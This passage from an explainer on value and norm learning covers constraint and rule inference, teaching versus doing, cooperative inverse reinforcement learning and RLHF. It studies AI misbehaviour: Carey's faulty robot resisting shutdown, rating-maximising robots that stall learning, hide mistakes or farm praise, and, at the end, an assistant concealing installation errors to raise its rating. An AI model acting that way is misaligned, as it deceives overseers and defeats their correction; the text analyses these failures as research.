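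A learner must also decide whether a norm is about actions or results. "Don't put mud on the rug" prohibits an action, while "see that the rug stays clean" also requires a person to remove mud that somebody else left. People tend to interpret rules as being about actions, and Heyes cites modelling and experiments by Shaun Nichols and colleagues suggesting that ordinary statistical learning can explain this. Suppose a child hears about four violations, and in each one someone put mud on the rug. If the rule were about results, and half of its violations were failures to remove other people's mud, the chance that all four examples would involve putting mud on the rug would be (½)⁴, or one in sixteen. The examples therefore favour the narrower rule by sixteen to one.

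### Four targets and a shortcut

For an artificial learner, the distinction depends on what the target can refer to. Suppose the person in the rug example has dirty shoes, and each step costs 1. The straight route still takes four steps and the detour six. Four different targets explain the detour:

- A reward on the end state: the person loses 5 if the rug is dirty when they reach the desk.
- A reward on actions: the person loses 5 for crossing the rug, whether or not it gets dirty.
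- A constraint: the person must never step on the rug.
- A rule about the order of events: the person must not step on the rug until they have wiped their shoes.

The table shows what a robot with equally dirty wheels would do if it planned perfectly under each target.

| Target | Original room | Plastic sheet covers the rug | Only a 12-step detour is open | Doormat at the door, one step to use |
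|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the end state | Around | Across | Across | Wipes, then across |
| Reward on actions | Around | Around | Across | Around |
| Constraint | Around | Around | Around | Around |
| Rule about order | Around | Around | Around | Wipes, then across |

The first two targets explain the original walk equally well, but they lead to different behavior when the plastic sheet creates a shortcut. The reward on actions and the constraint still agree there, and differ only when keeping off the rug would lose the robot more reward than the penalty for stepping on it.

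### Inferring a constraint

Inverse constraint learning usually assumes that the learner knows the teacher's reward and has to find out what the teacher refuses to do to get it. Scobee and Sastry published a method in 2020 that builds on the maximum entropy model. If C is a set of constraints, the probability of a walk that obeys them is

P(walk | C) = exp( R(walk) ) / Z_C

where R is the known total reward and Z_C is the sum of exp R over all the walks that C allows. A walk that breaks a constraint has a probability of zero. The method has four steps:

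1. Calculate how probable each possible walk is under the known reward.
2. For each candidate constraint that no recorded walk breaks, add up the probability of the walks it would rule out.
3. Adopt the constraint that rules out the most, and recalculate the probabilities.
4. Stop when no remaining candidate would rule out much.

If a constraint rules out walks with a total probability of F, each recorded walk becomes 1/(1 − F) times as probable. Someone who cares only about speed would cross the rug with probability 0.88, so a constraint against stepping on it makes each recorded detour about 8.4 times as probable. In the simple version with two routes, the detour's probability rises from 0.12 to 1.

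The last step is needed because every constraint that the recordings happen to obey makes them more probable. Suppose the person could also have gone around the right-hand side of the rug in six steps but went left on all three walks. Once the rug is forbidden, forbidding the right-hand side as well doubles the probability of each walk, making the three walks together eight times as probable. Without a threshold, the learner would forbid everything the teacher hadn't done.

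Later work has tried to make constraints more general and less restrictive. Malik and colleagues (2021) represented them with a neural network, which suits robots with continuous movements. They found that the learned constraints could transfer to robots with different bodies. Kim and colleagues (2023) used demonstrations of several tasks that share constraints. If a person goes right on the way to the bookshelf, then the right-hand side is allowed, but a constraint on the rug still fits both errands.

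A strict constraint also has trouble with inconsistent teachers. The person crossed the rug on one walk in twenty, which rules out a constraint against crossing it, but a penalty of 4.94 fits all twenty walks.

### Inferring a rule

Matthias Scheutz's research group has developed a way to infer rules about the order of events. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, compare it with IRL. They write rules in linear temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "always" (G), "eventually" (F), "at the next step" (X) and "until" (U) to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The rule about wiping one's shoes becomes

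G(¬rug) ∨ (¬rug U wiped)

The person either never steps on the rug or stays off it until they have wiped their shoes. To evaluate a candidate rule like this, the learner takes the following steps:

1. It translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks as much of the past as the rule requires. Here, it has to remember whether the person has wiped their shoes.
2. It combines the automaton with the environment. A room of 30 squares becomes 60 states, because each square now has a "wiped" and an "unwiped" version.
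3. It calculates the violation cost of the teacher's behaviour. This is the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete for the remaining record to obey the rule, with later steps discounted.
4. It subtracts the violation cost of behaving at random.

Someone who walks straight across the rug with dirty shoes is on it for the first three steps after the door. With a discount factor of 0.9, the violation cost is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44. The detour has a violation cost of zero. The comparison with random behaviour excludes rules that are hard to break. The person obeys the rule "stay inside the walls", but so does anyone who wanders at random, so the rule scores zero. The learner searches for short formulas with very negative scores using genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates.

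To show why rules about the past matter, Kasenberg and colleagues simulated a robot that must care for a patient only while it has the patient's consent. At each step, the patient gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The robot must act on the latest signal, which may have come many steps earlier. The researchers gave an IRL algorithm 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each and repeated the experiment 500 times. In every trial, the resulting policy chose wrongly on 30 to 70% of steps.

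The example doesn't quite show their conclusion that no reward function on the present state can lead to the right behaviour. The state includes whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so a robot can obey the rule without any further memory by repeating its last action until it gets a new signal. A reward that depends on both state and action could produce this policy, but the experiment let the reward depend only on the state. Because the patient's next signal doesn't depend on the present state, such a reward makes the same action best in every state. The robot then always gives care, never gives it, or is indifferent, which fits an error rate of around half.

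The rule about shoes illustrates their point more clearly. The square next to the rug is the same whether or not the person has wiped their shoes, so a learner whose states are squares can't represent the rule with a reward on states and actions. Designers could add the missing fact to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues argue that they would have to know in advance which facts about the past will matter, which is nearly the same as knowing the norm. Putting the whole past into the state would avoid this problem, but then no state would ever occur twice. In norm inference, the learner instead uses the automaton to work out what to remember as it learns.

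Norm inference needs a list of relevant facts, such as "wiped", and its search is slow. Kasenberg and colleagues didn't run it on the consent example, where they expected it to take a long time to find the rule. They tested it on agents that followed no norm but maximised random rewards on a grid of 16 squares. In many of the 50 trials, a learner that obeyed the inferred rules earned nearly as much reward as the agent it had watched. They compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts something's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, whether or not it does. But a rule that predicts behaviour may still be wrong about what the teacher wants, as it was for the children who saw the snail shell.

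### Must the target be a reward function?

Supporters of reward functions argue that any task an intelligent agent can carry out can be framed as maximising reward. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that this requires the state to contain everything relevant about the past. Otherwise, a reward function can't easily express wishes that extend over time, such as to keep a promise.

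Adding the right facts to the state largely meets this objection. With 60 states instead of 30, an ordinary penalty for stepping on the rug in an "unwiped" state expresses the rule about shoes. A large enough penalty can also imitate a strict constraint. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the penalties for all future steps total at most 10, so the robot would never accept a penalty above 10 just to save steps. But it would still accept small risks for convenience. If a route had a 5% chance of making it slide onto the rug, a penalty of 20 would amount to only 1 on average, which the robot would accept to save two steps.

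Another option is to assign a value to each complete history instead of adding up rewards step by step. This can express any rule about the past, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it makes inference much harder, because the person's behavior can always be explained by saying they value exactly the sequence of actions they took, as with the tailor-made reward among the degenerate pairs. They suggest two compromises: temporal logic, and "reward machines", which use a small memory to determine which rewards apply. Both can express rules about the past and are still compact enough to learn.

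Their second objection is that people can't always rank their options, and more memory doesn't help with this. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither without considering them equally good. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary in the second country would make it the better choice, but the person may remain just as undecided. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A learner that saw people choose each option half the time would infer that the options are equally good, and could wrongly conclude that a slightly higher salary would make one of them better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using several numbers or a range of values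 for each option, so that the learner can recognise a hard choice and leave it unresolved.

Their third objection is that a reward records how good something is but not why. Someone who wants to be helpful has to judge what would help in each new situation, which depends on the other person's goals. They propose modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then chooses. They acknowledge that choices alone may not reveal the standards.

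These objections matter less when a task is narrow and people are willing to trade off the values involved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning a reward function in such cases. Choosing a route home is probably one of them, since most drivers can decide how many extra minutes they would accept for a quieter road.

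## What changes when the teacher is teaching on purpose and the learner can ask?

Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them can choose actions that make their wishes clear, whereas drivers on their way home aren't trying to teach anyone which roads they like. A robot that can ask questions also doesn't have to rely on what it happens to see.

### Doing a task and showing it

A cook making chicken for dinner washes their hands after touching the raw meat. If a beginner is watching, the cook may make a point of washing them thoroughly in plain view. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Showing versus Doing* to distinguish doing a task from showing it. Someone showing a task considers what an observer will conclude from their actions as well as what those actions achieve.

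Their model builds showing out of doing. If d is a demonstration and r is a target, then

P_do(d | r) is the probability of d from a noisily rational teacher who ignores the observer

P_literal(r | d) ∝ P_do(d | r) P(r)

P_show(d | r) ∝ P_literal(r | d)^α

The second line describes a literal learner, which assumes that the teacher is only doing the task. The third describes a teacher who favours demonstrations that lead this learner to the right target, with α setting how strongly. A learner that allows for teaching adds one more step, and researchers call it pragmatic:

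P_pragmatic(r | d) ∝ P_show(d | r) P(r)

Suppose a person enters a room and wants to reach either the bookshelf or the desk. The bookshelf is straight ahead. The desk is ahead and to the left, and walking forward and then left takes as long as walking left and then forward. A robot carrying tea has to set off for one of the two after seeing only the first stretch of the walk. It treats both goals as equally likely, and the person always takes a shortest route.

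Someone who is only doing the task starts forward half the time if they want the desk, and always if they want the bookshelf. A literal learner that sees them start forward therefore gives the bookshelf a probability of 1 / (1 + ½), or 0.67. If they start left, the learner is certain they want the desk. A teacher with α = 1 who wants the desk chooses each route in proportion to the probability the literal learner would then give the desk. That probability is ⅓ for starting forward and 1 for starting left, so the teacher starts left three times out of four. A pragmatic learner that sees a teacher start forward can therefore be more confident that they want the bookshelf, because a teacher who wanted the desk would probably have started left.

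| The person | Starts left if they want the desk | Probability of the bookshelf after a start forward, if the learner knows this |
|---|---|---|
| Is only doing the task | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Is showing, α = 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Always picks the clearest route | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Demonstrating an action can also change how the teacher moves. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations take on meaning once both teacher and learner understand that the action is a demonstration. Someone who stops at the edge of a rug, looks down and then walks slowly around it tells an observer more than someone who walks the same route without stopping.

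### How people and artificial teachers show

Ho, Littman and colleagues tested their model with two experiments on Mechanical Turk, each with sixty participants. In the first, participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half, the "doing" group, were paid for reaching the goal. The other half, the "showing" group, were paid according to how well a partner did on the task. The partner would see their moves but didn't know the goal. For two of the goals, some routes made the goal clearer than others. The showing group took a clear route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for the doing group.

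In the second experiment, each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the participant two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Those who were showing visited a wider variety of safe colours, and they returned an average of 1.38 times to squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, also recovered the rewards more accurately from their demonstrations than from the others'.

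The two groups earned about the same number of points. Extra steps on safe tiles carried no point penalty, so the experiment shows that people will take a roundabout route to teach, but not how much they would give up to do so.

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, replaced the people with two simulated robot arms and three coloured blocks. The arms had 35 possible goals, such as having the blue block next to the green one. If the green and red blocks start side by side, pushing the blue block up to them could demonstrate several goals, so moving the green block to the blue one is clearer.

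During training, a "pedagogical" teacher received an extra reward whenever it could work out its own goal from its own movements. A "pragmatic" learner received the same kind of reward. In situations chosen for their ambiguity, an ordinary teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher. The table shows the learner's accuracy at inferring goals multiplied by its accuracy at reaching them, averaged over five runs.

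| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogical teacher, literal learner | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Clear teaching matters most when there are few demonstrations, though even the smaller number totals 3,500. The results don't directly test nested inference, because neither robot had a model of the other. The learner inferred the goal of a demonstration by working out which goal would have led it to act the same way, and the teacher told it whether it was right.

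### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats teaching and learning as one problem. In a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, a human and a robot act in the same environment. Both receive the reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The players look for the pair of policies that brings the most reward on average.

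The robot in this game tries to satisfy the human's desires rather than adopt them as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, its goal should be for that person to have coffee, not to have coffee itself. No one has to tell the human to teach or the robot to learn, because both get more reward if the robot learns θ.

In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes a much larger batch. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person values staples slightly more.

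An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, their own work is worth 1.00. But the robot assumes an expert would do this only if θ were 0.5, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one of each gives a higher total whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

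The example proves that acting like an expert isn't always the best way to teach, even when the learner expects an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive teacher also tried to match the mix of features that the true reward would lead to, and so visited other good spots. The robot did significantly better after the instructive demonstrations, although it used ordinary maximum entropy IRL. It did best when it expected a moderately noisy teacher, because many different rewards can lead to the same optimal path.

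Finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its beliefs about θ. Such problems quickly become too large to solve, but Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their solutions to larger games, the human taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

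*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact many times. Its algorithms guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the value of the best joint policy, minus a loss per round that shrinks towards zero. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

### Is it safe to assume that the teacher is teaching?

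In the tea example, suppose the robot starts with a probability of only ¼ for the bookshelf. If the person starts forward, a literal learner raises this to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × ½) = 0.4. If they start left, it becomes certain that the goal is the desk. It takes the tea to the desk either way, and a person who wants the bookshelf cannot change that.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call this limit an inference ceiling. Their example is a robot helping someone build one of two block shapes. If the robot initially gives the right shape a probability below ⅓, it will complete the wrong one whatever the person does next, even if it assumes the person is more rational. A pragmatic robot, which reasons about a teacher who reasons about a literal learner, avoids the ceiling. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for an optimal solution in games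 where each goal can have its own distinguishing action.

But the person may not be teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse: treating a teacher as someone who is only doing the task, or treating someone who is only doing the task as a teacher. In the tea example, suppose a person who is showing always picks the clearest route, and the pragmatic learner assumes this. The chances that the tea ends up in the right place are as follows:

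| Person | Learner | Tea in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Pragmatic | 100% |
| Showing | Literal | 75% |
| Doing | Literal | 75% |
| Doing | Pragmatic | 62.5% |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order of rows holds in every game with a shared payoff, though some rows may tie. The first row is at least as good as the second because the pragmatic learner is by definition the best response to a person who is showing. The second is at least as good as the third because a person who shows does at least as well with a literal learner as one who doesn't. The third is at least as good as the last because the literal learner is the best response to a person who is only doing the task.

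Which learner is better overall depends on how many people teach, so the proof doesn't show that the literal learner is better. Here the pragmatic learner does better on average if more than a third of people teach.

But real teachers also differ from the model. Milli and Dragan tested both the literal and the pragmatic learner on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho, Littman and colleagues had collected. The literal learner did slightly better than the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't significant. The teaching model fit only 70% of these people better than the doing model did. In simulations, this mixture lowered the pragmatic learner's accuracy to 90%. That was still higher than the literal learner's, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

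A model that predicts people better may not solve this, because it can become more accurate on actions whose meaning is already obvious and less accurate on ambiguous ones, where the learner most needs accuracy. In one of Milli and Dragan's examples, the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at inferring the target. They suggest making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate theories of teaching.

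Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate, and so gives them more control. This argument is good when people know how the robot will interpret them. In the tea example, someone who knows this can always get the tea to the right place, but someone who doesn't and walks to the desk by the forward route will find the tea at the bookshelf.

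### When is a question worth asking?

A robot can avoid some of this guesswork by asking. After one detour around the rug, the earlier calculation gave a probability of 0.47 that the person wanted it kept clean. While the robot is unsure, its best choice is to go around, which takes 6 steps, even if it knows that the rug isn't slippery. If it can ask whether the rug is off limits and get a true answer, it will go around with probability 0.47 and cross, which takes 4 steps, with probability 0.53. The average falls to 4.94 steps, so asking saves about one step on average for a single trip, and much more in total if the robot will make the trip every day.

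Reducing uncertainty isn't always useful. If the robot learns that the rug is not off limits, it may still be uncertain whether the person fears slipping on it. Asking would resolve that uncertainty but wouldn't change the robot's route.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this reasoning to assistants based on language models. Their method, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how good its next action would be after each answer. It asks only if

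expected value after the answer − cost of asking and answering > value of acting now

On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences without training, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often answered first. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well, and generally asked fewer clarifying questions when set to reason for longer. Language models played the users in these tests, so the results don't show how well the method would estimate a real person's patience.

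An answer in words also depends on the teacher and learner seeing the situation the same way. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared demonstrations with language in a cooperative teaching game. When the teacher and learner perceived different things, language lost more effectiveness than demonstrations did, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

### Deferring to the teacher

A robot can also propose an action and let the person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain about U.

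Suppose a robot is about to shampoo the rug. It gives a probability of 0.7 that this is worth 4 to the owner and 0.3 that it ruins the rug, which is worth −6. Acting immediately is worth 2.8 − 1.8 = 1 on average. If the robot waits, a rational owner will stop it only when the shampoo would ruin the rug, so waiting is worth 2.8. The gain over the robot's best alternative is

min( P(U > 0) E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) E[−U | U < 0] ) = min(2.8, 1.8) = 1.8

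If the owner is rational, the gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The robot has a reason to leave its off switch working because it can learn about U from the owner's decision. If it thought the owner pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the best alternative.

But the owner may make the wrong decision. If this happens with probability e, waiting is worth 2.8 − 4.6e, and the robot should wait only if e is below 0.39. If the robot is 95% sure that the shampoo is safe, the limit falls to about 0.07. A robot that is completely sure has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also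 finds that with a boundedly rational human, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

Deferring even to a rational person can be a mistake if the assistant and the person know different things. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The code works on only one of two equally likely versions of the operating system. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and the user knows which version is installed. Running modern code on the old version crashes the computer, which is worth −5. Suppose compatible code is worth 3 and running old code on the new version is worth −2.

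If the assistant always asks, the user doesn't know which code they are approving. Their best policy is to approve on the new version and refuse on the old one, which yields only 0.25 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the user learns from the question that the code is modern, and the average rises to 1. If the assistant could say which code it had, the average would be 1.5. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will obey shutdown requests under several conditions, including that it knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

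A robot may also be wrong about what the person could want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person says and whatever it learns about θ. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average payoff, which outweighs the gains from all the others.

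A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty robot still expects to do better by continuing. The earlier guarantees don't apply, since they assume the robot has correct beliefs about θ and knows how θ determines the reward. Carey argues that designers would need to make the robot uncertain about everything that might matter, which is impractical.

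Programming the robot to shut down on command, regardless of its beliefs, raises the average to 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the command works, it will, and the average becomes negative again. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a correct robot shut down when it should be working. A reward equal to what it would otherwise have received fails if avoiding the button brings even a trivial benefit. He leaves the problem open, but argues for systems whose obedience depends on something simpler than an entire model of what people want, such as one small module that engineers have verified.

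## How should a learner read ratings and approval?

An owner who doesn't want to demonstrate a task or answer questions can still rate a robot's performance. The owner gives a rating on purpose, and it is about the robot's own behaviour, so it may seem easier to interpret than a walk around a rug. But the designer has to decide whether the robot should try to collect good ratings or treat each one as evidence of what the owner wants.

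### Collecting praise or learning from it

Both designs have been tried. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Cobot, an early software agent in a text-based online world. Cobot added people's rewards and punishments to the rewards from its environment and tried to maximise the total. TAMER, a later framework by Knox and Stone, learns a model of the person's rewards instead. But a robot that can predict ratings may still use its predictions to collect more ratings.

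Cederborg describes several situations in which a robot that maximises ratings would behave differently from one that tries to do what its teacher wants. Suppose an owner presses a plus button three times and a minus button once in an average lesson, and stops the lessons once the robot has learned the task. A robot that learns in five lessons scores a total of 10, but it would score 100 if it dragged the learning out to 50 lessons.

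| Situation | Robot that maximises ratings | Robot that treats ratings as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Praise stops once the robot has learned the task | Learns slowly | Learns as fast as it can |
| The teacher criticises more than they praise | Makes lessons unpleasant so that the teacher gives up | Uses the criticism to find out what not to do |
| The teacher hasn't noticed a mistake | Hides it | Has a reason to reveal it |
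| Cleaning up earns praise | Secretly makes a mess, then cleans it up | Has no reason to make a mess |

Cederborg and Oudeyer explain the difference in the third row. Revealing a possible mistake may lower the rating the robot can expect, but it makes that rating more accurate.

Cederborg suggests looking at how a designer reacts to such behaviour. A designer who admires the slow learner's cleverness may have wanted a system that maximises ratings. One who considers the behaviour a failure has probably made a wrong assumption about what the buttons mean.

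### How people use reward buttons

In experiments that Cederborg reviews, an agent moved to a bad location and then returned to its starting point through a series of good actions. People tended to give it more positive than negative feedback over the whole circuit. They routinely gave more reward for solving a problem than punishment for creating it.

This could happen on a small scale at the edge of the rug. Suppose the owner presses minus once when the robot steps onto the rug from the door, and plus twice when it steps back. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round trip is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, and repeating it forever is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 4.2. Reaching the desk by the six-step detour, if the owner gives 5 points for it, is worth only 5 × 0.9⁵, or about 3. A robot that maximises ratings will therefore step on and off the rug forever.

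If the feedback had the form of potential shaping, the round trip would bring no net reward. The owner would have to give exactly 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for stepping off. Cederborg sees little reason to expect people to do this, even if they care only about where the robot ends up. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) reports that people failed to teach simple learners to follow a trail on a nine-square grid. The learners often found circuits that brought them unlimited reward without completing the task.

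The policy shaping algorithm avoids this problem by treating feedback as a judgment of whether the action was right. Approval makes the robot more likely to repeat the action in the same state, and disapproval makes it less likely. For example, suppose the robot starts with even odds that stepping onto the rug from the door is right, and assumes that each judgment is correct with probability 0.8. After three disapprovals and one approval, the probability that the step is right falls to about 0.06. The praise for stepping off the rug affects only what the robot does when it is already on the rug. Cederborg reports that policy shaping works well with human teachers.

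But people also use the buttons in ways that don't fit this interpretation. Cederborg and Oudeyer cite a study in which people sometimes rewarded a robot they could see was doing badly, to encourage it. They did this less when they had a separate button for encouragement. Cederborg adds that neither model tested in the experiments on circuits fully captured how people used the buttons. He warns against assuming that smiles and frowns work the same way as plus and minus buttons.

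People may also change the kind of feedback they give as the learner improves. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 208 participants for a game in which one person, the learner, steered a robot to collect objects. The other, the teacher, knew what the objects were worth and sent written feedback after each of ten rounds. The feedback included praise or criticism in 63% of rounds, a description of what was valuable in 34%, and a statement of what the learner should have done in 6%. Teachers mostly gave descriptions at first and moved towards praise as the learners' scores rose.

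Sumers and colleagues then built artificial learners that infer the teacher's rewards from such messages. "Good job" is evidence that the teacher likes the features of what the robot has just done, while "yellow is bad" is evidence about yellow objects wherever they are. One of these learners, given additional assumptions about how people communicate, came close to human performance.

### Feedback as a choice

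Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to interpret feedback. They treat it as a choice from a set of options, some of which may never be stated. Each option c stands for some behaviour of the robot, written ψ(c). If the person is noisily rational, the probability that they choose c is

P(c | r) = exp( β r(ψ(c)) ) / Σ exp( β r(ψ(c′)) )

where r is the reward function that the learner wants to infer, the sum runs over all the options c′, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If an option stands for several possible behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

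| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two walks | The walk they prefer |
| Demonstration | Any possible walk | The walk they took |
| Push | A push in any direction | The robot's path, smoothly bent to follow the push |
| Off switch | Switch the robot off or do nothing | The robot stays where it is, or carries on |
| "Avoid the rug" | Any other instruction | Any route that keeps off the rug |
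| Plus or minus | The other button | Plus: what the robot did. Minus: what the person expected it to do |
| Condition of the room | Any other condition | Past behaviour that would have led to it |

The last row describes how a robot can learn from a room before it has seen anyone in it. If a rug on the shortest route is spotless, people have probably been walking around it.

The row for plus and minus reflects evidence that people judge a robot relative to their expectations. Suppose the robot crosses the rug and the owner presses plus. As before, crossing is worth −4 if the owner cares only about speed and −9 if they also want the rug kept clean, and the robot considers these equally likely. If the owner expected the robot to take the six-step detour, the plus lowers the probability that they want a clean rug from 0.5 to 0.05. If they expected the robot to wander around the furniture for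 twelve steps without touching the rug, the plus lowers that probability only to 0.49, because the owner would probably be pleased with the robot's progress whether or not they cared about the rug.

The same reasoning helps with instructions. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The type of feedback a person chooses can be informative too. An owner who switches a robot off instead of nudging it probably thinks the robot was about to do something very bad.

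A robot can combine different types of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, and can ask for the type it expects to learn most from. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons were better for later refinement. The main risk is that the robot is wrong about which options the person had. For example, it might assume its owner chose to let it carry on when the owner was asleep.

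### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Comparisons are the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers widely use to train language models, usually after training them on written examples. A simple version has three steps:

1. People see two responses to the same request, or two recordings of a robot, and choose the one they prefer.
2. Engineers train a reward model, which gives each response a number, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
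3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

According to *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book, an online course, developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better. The lecture also describes preferences as an imperfect way to formulate the problem.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the general choice formula with two options:

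P(first preferred) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −β(G₁ − G₂) ) )

where G₁ and G₂ are the total values of the two responses or recordings. As with the choice between the detour and the straight route, how often people prefer one option shows how much more they value it, provided β is known.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that if people see everything that happens and choose according to the formula, enough comparisons determine the value of every possible sequence of states, up to a constant. The rewards for individual states may remain ambiguous, but the learner can still determine which policy is best.

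RLHF combines the two ways of using ratings. The second step treats people's choices as evidence of what they want, and the third treats the resulting reward model's score as the goal. If the reward model overestimates the value of some behaviour, the third step will encourage it.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

A rater scores what they think happened. In 2017, people judging a simulated robot hand misinterpreted its movements. If the hand is in front of a ball, for example, it may look as though it has grasped it. A user of ChatGPT may give an answer a thumbs up without seeing the web pages it was based on. Lang and colleagues therefore add the rater's beliefs to the formula. Let B(s | o) be the probability the rater assigns to the events s after observing o. The value of the recording to the rater is then

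G_seen(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

where the sum runs over everything that might have happened. The rater compares these perceived values, but standard RLHF interprets the choices as if they were comparisons of the real ones.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs software while the rater sees only a log. It has installed a driver, which is worth 1 point, and must decide whether to install a second package, CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages switched off. A failure then leaves no trace in the log, but it subtracts 6 points instead of 5 because the rater would object to the concealment.

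Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks the assistant is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried. The total is 1 − 6 = −5 if it hid a failure and 1 if it never tried, so the rater values the log at the average, −2. A log that shows a failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the rater's estimate by 2, although it lowers the true total by 1.

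| What the assistant does after installing the driver | Real average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

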